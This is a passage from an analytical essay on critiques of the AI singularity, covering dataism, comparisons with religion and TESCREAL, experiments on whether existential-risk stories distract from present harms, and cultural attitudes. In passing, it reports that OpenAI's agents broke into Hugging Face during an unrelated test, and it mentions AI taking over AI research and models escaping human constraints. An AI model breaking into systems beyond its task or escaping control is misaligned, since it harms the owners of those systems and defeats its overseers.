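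So secrecy has not given any company a long lead, which is roughly what Donoho's account predicts. But most of these downloadable models come without their training data, and rerunning the training would cost far more than a university could afford. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Even with complete instructions, nobody could repeat that training with a few clicks. Frictionless reproducibility now describes work on small models and on improving released ones much better than it describes frontier research.

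The practices that Donoho offers as an alternative to the singularity are also the ones that would make it easiest for AI to take over AI research, though he does not draw this conclusion. He remarks that a scientist need not always take part, because a script can fetch the data and code, run the experiment and add modifications. An AI agent can write that script, and a shared data set, code that runs and a single score give it what it needs to try thousands of changes and keep the good ones.

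### Three explanations that do not fit together

Lanier, Katz and Donoho agree that stories about autonomous machines hide human activity. But they disagree about what should replace those stories, so a reader can't simply combine their accounts.

Donoho wants data and code to be available immediately, in full and without anyone having to ask permission. Lanier told UnHerd that the open culture movement, in which people copied music freely and stopped caring who had made it, was a "gigantic wrong turn" that must not be repeated with AI. If every contributor could demand credit and payment, some of the friction that Donoho is glad to see gone would return. Recording who made what need not slow anyone down much, but negotiating over each item would. Researchers could exempt academic work from payment, though companies would then have a reason to obtain their data through universities.

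Donoho argues that scoring research with a single number focuses a whole community on improving that number, while Katz argues that such numbers serve the interests of whoever chooses them and leave out what they can't measure. Both can be right about the same contest. A score for image captions let researchers improve them quickly, but it also rewarded programs that identified a group of men and missed the child they were protecting.

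Katz and Donoho also differ over how much progress there is to explain. Katz thought that much of the AI revolution was a change of name, while Donoho thought that the advances were real but their cause was misunderstood. Events since 2017 have counted against Katz's view of the advances. They have mostly supported his view that large companies hold the power, which Donoho called a misleading narrative, because only a few firms can afford to train the leading models.

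None of the three accounts excludes a future singularity, since an intelligence explosion could have human causes. The practices Donoho describes would also speed up machines that improve machines. Katz's evidence concerns what companies said about AI up to 2016 and does not limit what they might build later. Lanier's description of AI as a collaboration is compatible with a loss of control, because a collaboration can escape its members' control, as in a financial panic.

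The dependence on people that Lanier describes could limit a singularity only if AI kept needing new human work, because people would then set the pace. In 2014, it was reasonable to think that machine translation had this need. Since then, systems have learned from their own trials and from machine-written text, so a continuing need for human work is doubtful in mathematics and programming. It remains plausible for slang, taste and manners, which people keep changing. A company could test this by giving a model unlimited practice but no new human data for several years, and then asking native speakers whether it still sounded like a native speaker.

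## The singularity and dataism as systems of belief

Lanier's complaint about AI is partly about religion. Lanier thinks technically minded people rejected traditional superstitions, looked for something more scientific, and then rebuilt the superstitions around machines. Other critics say much the same about trust in big data. They mostly ask why people hold these beliefs, which is a separate question from whether the beliefs are true.

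### Dataism

Dataism is the belief that data flows are the best guide to truth and value, and that algorithms should therefore make decisions. The columnist David Brooks popularized the word in 2013, and the Dutch media scholar José van Dijck made it a term of criticism. In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, van Dijck (2014) calls it a "widespread secular belief" in which people assume that online data records human behaviour objectively and trust the companies, government agencies and universities that collect and interpret it.

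Her best example against the first belief is a study of people who had searched the web for "home mortgage". Six weeks later they were searching for insurance and taxes, after three months for furniture, and after six months for swimming pools and patio accessories. Somebody found this pattern by asking what new homeowners buy, although it seems to emerge from the data by itself. A doctor or a criminologist would have looked for something else in the same searches.

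Van Dijck's case for the second belief is weaker. She infers trust from the fact that people hand over personal information in exchange for free services, but they might do so without trusting anyone. In a 2015 University of Pennsylvania survey, 58 per cent of Americans said both that they wanted control over what marketers learned about them and that they had accepted having little. Such resignation leads people to hand over their information just as trust does.

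The historian Yuval Noah Harari made dataism famous in his book *Homo Deus* (2016). His Cambridge lecture that year, *The Rise of Data Religion* (Harari, 2016), summarised it as the belief that the universe is a flow of data, that organisms are algorithms, and that humanity's vocation is to build an all-encompassing data-processing system and then merge into it. The practical promise is that an algorithm with enough biometric data will understand people better than they understand themselves, which would make elections and free markets obsolete.

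In the Noema interview *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, Harari says that authority once came from God through popes and kings, then moved to people's own feelings, and is now moving to companies with enough data to advise people on what to study or whom to marry. In one of his examples, a bank refuses a loan because "the algorithm said no", and nobody at the bank can explain why. He expects health care to be decisive in this shift, since most people will accept constant monitoring of their bodies if it catches cancer early.

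Harari told Noema that he was not calling dataism good, though readers often take him for a dataist. He also said there was "a good chance" that the algorithms' supreme authority would be just a myth, and that people would grant them that authority anyway, so dataism could prevail even if it were false.

### How dataism differs from belief in a singularity

Dataism gives authority to data now, while belief in a singularity is an expectation about the future. A hospital that always follows a scoring program over its doctors' judgement is acting on dataism even if nobody there has heard of superintelligence. Good and Vinge expected machines to surpass people, but neither thought that data should settle questions of value. Chris Anderson's claim that "correlation is enough" applies dataism only to truth, since he was writing about science, not how to live.

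When an interviewer asked Harari how dataism and the singularity were related, he answered that dataism "is very close to singularity". He defined the singularity as the point beyond which human imagination fails because everything we assume about people and the world can be changed. Merging with a universal data system would certainly meet this definition, which treats the singularity as a limit to understanding.

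The connection is looser than he suggests, though. People can surrender control to a bad algorithm as easily as to a good one. If every bank refused loans on the advice of a mediocre program, applicants would face decisions they could neither understand nor appeal, even though no machine had become intelligent. A society could also build a superintelligence and refuse to let it decide anything important.

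### What critics compare with religion

Robert Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, setting popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec beside ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, including the Book of Revelation. Kurzweil and Moravec expect people to copy their minds into computers, or "upload" them.

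| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will end it | God's plan | The evolution of technology |
| When | Soon | Soon |
| What comes next | A purified kingdom | A virtual world of machine minds |
| How people enter it | In glorified, angelic bodies | As software |
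| What happens to the dead | They rise | Computers simulate them |

The match is close, and it includes the parts of Kurzweil's work that look least scientific, such as his hope of recreating his father. Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the Judaeo-Christian tradition, but a table of similarities can't show that. People outside that tradition also fear death and miss their parents, so similar hopes could arise independently.

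Geraci also offers evidence of how widely the idea has spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, a California school that Kurzweil co-founded. But people who read the books do not necessarily believe them, and many roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed such claims.

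Lanier compares fewer features and relies on his own knowledge of the industry. He sees in the belief in a singularity "an anticipation of a threshold, an end of days", after which believers expect a new being to gain supreme power soon. He likens this to one superstitious idea of God, as an entity that runs the world and should be held in terrified awe. He adds that the belief serves an elite much as some religions served their priests, which restates his economic argument in religious terms.

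In *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia compares the singularity with a different religion, Gnosticism. This was a group of ancient movements which taught that the material world was badly made and that the spirit can escape it through knowledge. Ganascia bases the comparison on the history of ideas, and he also directly criticizes the extrapolation from Moore's law. Early Christian leaders condemned the Gnostics as heretics. If the same modern books resemble both Christian and Gnostic teaching, such resemblances are easy to find, and each one is weaker evidence of where the idea of the singularity came from.

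Interviews and the history of movements give more direct evidence. Kurzweil eventually answered "Yes" when asked whether AI was his religion, according to Value The Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*. The investor Peter Thiel has said that modern technology has an apocalyptic dimension and that it would be strange not to relate this to the Bible, according to National Catholic Reporter. VoegelinView describes a church called Way of the Future, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski closed in 2021 and reopened in 2023, saying that several thousand people wanted "a spiritual connection with AI". *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes leading figures in the AI industry as a new breed of prophets who make great promises and issue warnings.

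These people are a small and unusual part of the field. Some believers have also behaved quite unlike a religious congregation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian Principles" (2000) described the singularity as a secular event that its supporters should work to bring about. Within a year, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be kind, and he has since become the best-known opponent of building one.

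### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general AI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace belief in a coming superintelligence to political ideas more than religious ones. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group seven movements whose initials form the acronym. These are transhumanism, which wants technology to overcome human limits; extropianism, an early Californian version of it; singularitarianism; cosmism, which hopes to spread minds through space; rationalism, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with a given amount of money; and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

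1. These movements inspired and helped to fund the companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task.
2. The movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.
3. The pursuit of AGI inherits the faults of eugenics. It ranks beings by intelligence and promises a utopia while harming people who are already badly off.
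4. Nobody can say what a system meant to do everything is for, so nobody can test properly whether it is safe.
5. Developers should therefore build systems with narrow, stated purposes instead.

The first premise has good support. DeepMind's founders, for instance, met Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference. The second is true of some people. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

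In a 2023 reply to earlier statements of the TESCREAL idea, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh likened it to a conspiracy theory and pointed to a long left-wing tradition within transhumanism. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) objected that the label lumps together people who disagree. Some effective altruists, for example, work at companies that are building general AI, while others campaign to stop those companies.

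The argument's weak step is from the second premise to the third. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed correlation and regression, the statistical methods from which much of data analysis grew. His politics may explain what he chose to measure, but they don't make a correlation wrong. Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument when they ask who decides what counts as intelligence and who is harmed by mistakes.

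The fourth premise is their best, and it doesn't depend on the history. An engineer can test a bridge because somebody has specified the load. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of something else, which is the kind of surprise to expect from a system without a defined range of uses. But a general system can still be tested for particular dangers, and general systems have produced results, such as new proofs, that narrow ones had not. The premise is therefore a stronger reason to restrict what such systems may do until tests improve than it is never to build them.

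### From "this resembles a religion" to "this is false"

Critics often use the comparison to religion as a refutation. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that phrases like "Rapture of the Nerds" make the debate itself seem illegitimate. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 Washington Post article in which critics said that claims about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) "sound closer to a religion than research".

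The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, the physicist who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it gives the universe a beginning, as Genesis does. Astronomers measured the sky and established that the theory was right.

A more careful version of the argument is that predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record, so the next one will probably fail too. This reasoning from past cases has some force against someone who offers only a conviction and a date, but much less against someone who offers a measurement. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace may be mistaken, but it doesn't depend on interpreting a prophecy, and checking it requires better data on AI research.

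The comparison with religion also covers only some claims about the singularity. Eden separates a singularity of artificial intelligence, in which machines surpass people and may endanger them, from one in which people merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing. Most of what Geraci compares with scripture, including uploading and resurrection, belongs to the second. Someone could reject all of these ideas and still expect machines to take over AI research. Geraci wants the religious content discussed openly "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", and he does not claim that the forecasts are false.

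*Big bang, low bar* argues that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Showing that believers have psychological reasons for their fear doesn't make the outcome improbable enough. But because anyone can imagine a disaster, the principle only supports investigating a danger for which there is some mechanism and some evidence, and it doesn't establish how likely that danger is.

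The comparison does affect how much weight testimony deserves. A belief that comes from a fear of death is not evidence for or against a singularity, and neither is an announcement that serves a company's interests.

### Fixed dates and failed ones

Religion may help explain why people like exact dates. A date turns a vague hope into something to prepare for, and the most attractive date is one the believer will live to see. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, and he has taken many supplements in the hope of living that long.

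In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no tendency for forecasters to place it just within their own lifetimes. More than a third of the predictions, however, put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. An arrival date in that range is soon enough to matter, but forecasters won't soon be embarrassed if they are wrong, which explains the pattern without assuming that they fear death.

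Religious movements also show what can happen when a predicted date passes. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, most of them left. Some decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group. *When Prophecy Fails*, published in 1956, reported that members of a small flying-saucer group sought converts more eagerly after the flood they predicted did not come. In 2025, however, Thomas Kelly used archival records to report that the group had soon abandoned its beliefs and that the researchers studying it had interfered with it. The well-known idea that failure strengthens faith is therefore much less secure than its fame suggests.

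The redefinition of the singularity as something gentle that has already begun resembles the Adventists' belief in that both are hard to disprove. It is a better parallel than von Foerster's doomsday in November 2026, which cannot test the comparison because it had no followers to disappoint. The parallel is still imperfect, because Kurzweil's date has not passed and Altman was responding to real progress.

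AI also differs from a church in the consequences of failure. Investors who want a return are less patient than believers who expect a reward in heaven. Lanier describes a cycle in which researchers promise too much, disappoint their backers, and then lose funding, companies and careers.

### Do stories of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A common practical objection to talk of the singularity is that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) says that people overestimate the danger of an AI that wipes out humanity and massively underestimate lost privacy, deepfakes and social scoring. A 2023 *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" for similar reasons.

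Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

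The frightening headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

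In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects in that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. In the larger third experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

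This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of risk, and it counts against Spiegel's view that people underestimate present harms relative to distant ones. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person's total concern can grow, but a parliamentary committee has fixed time and a foundation has a fixed budget. Five headlines read once in an online survey can't show how a government would divide its time after years of such coverage. Hoes makes a suitably limited claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

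Stories of extinction may also do little to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when they dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see themselves in a story about the whole species. Campaigners who fear extinction might therefore draw more attention to that risk by starting with unemployment.

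### Is the worry mainly Western?

Dresp-Langley and colleagues argued in 2019 that mainly Westerners worry about the singularity, and that religion is the reason. They contrasted Christianity, in which only God may create people, with Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, which has many gods. They also contrasted the cartoon robot Astro Boy, whom everybody likes, with a lifelike female android that many Westerners would find eerie. Japanese, Chinese and Korean people, they wrote, "do not feel upset about artificial life and humanoids at all".

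They cite no survey for this. Geraci gives more support for the religious half of the claim. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots, and the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. But in 1970 Mori also described and named the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human, such as the eerie android.

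The two accounts also conflict. Geraci uses Christianity to explain why Westerners long for superhuman machines, while Dresp-Langley and colleagues use it to explain why Westerners fear them. Because Christianity fits both attitudes, it can't by itself explain either.

Polls support part of the claim. In a 2023 Ipsos survey, about a quarter of people in Japan said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with more than 60 per cent in the United States. But being nervous about products is different from expecting a singularity. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, those from Asia gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within about 30 years, while those from North America gave it an even chance within 74. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese company SoftBank, has predicted a singularity for years and looks forward to it.

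*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether extinction should count as the most important risk. It argues that treating it as such suits wealthy parties in the global North while people elsewhere suffer now. It mentions Kenya, where organised misinformation was a problem before language models existed.

China is the hardest case for a religious explanation. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.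 The party is officially atheist, so its theorists' fear is unlikely to come from Genesis.

One essay doesn't show what most Chinese people think, and its argument may have come from Western writers. Governments also have their own reasons to dislike anything they can't control. But between 2019 and 2026 Chinese religion hardly changed while AI changed enormously, so AI's growing capability explains the essay better than culture does. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking the same questions in many countries and comparing religious with non-religious people within each.
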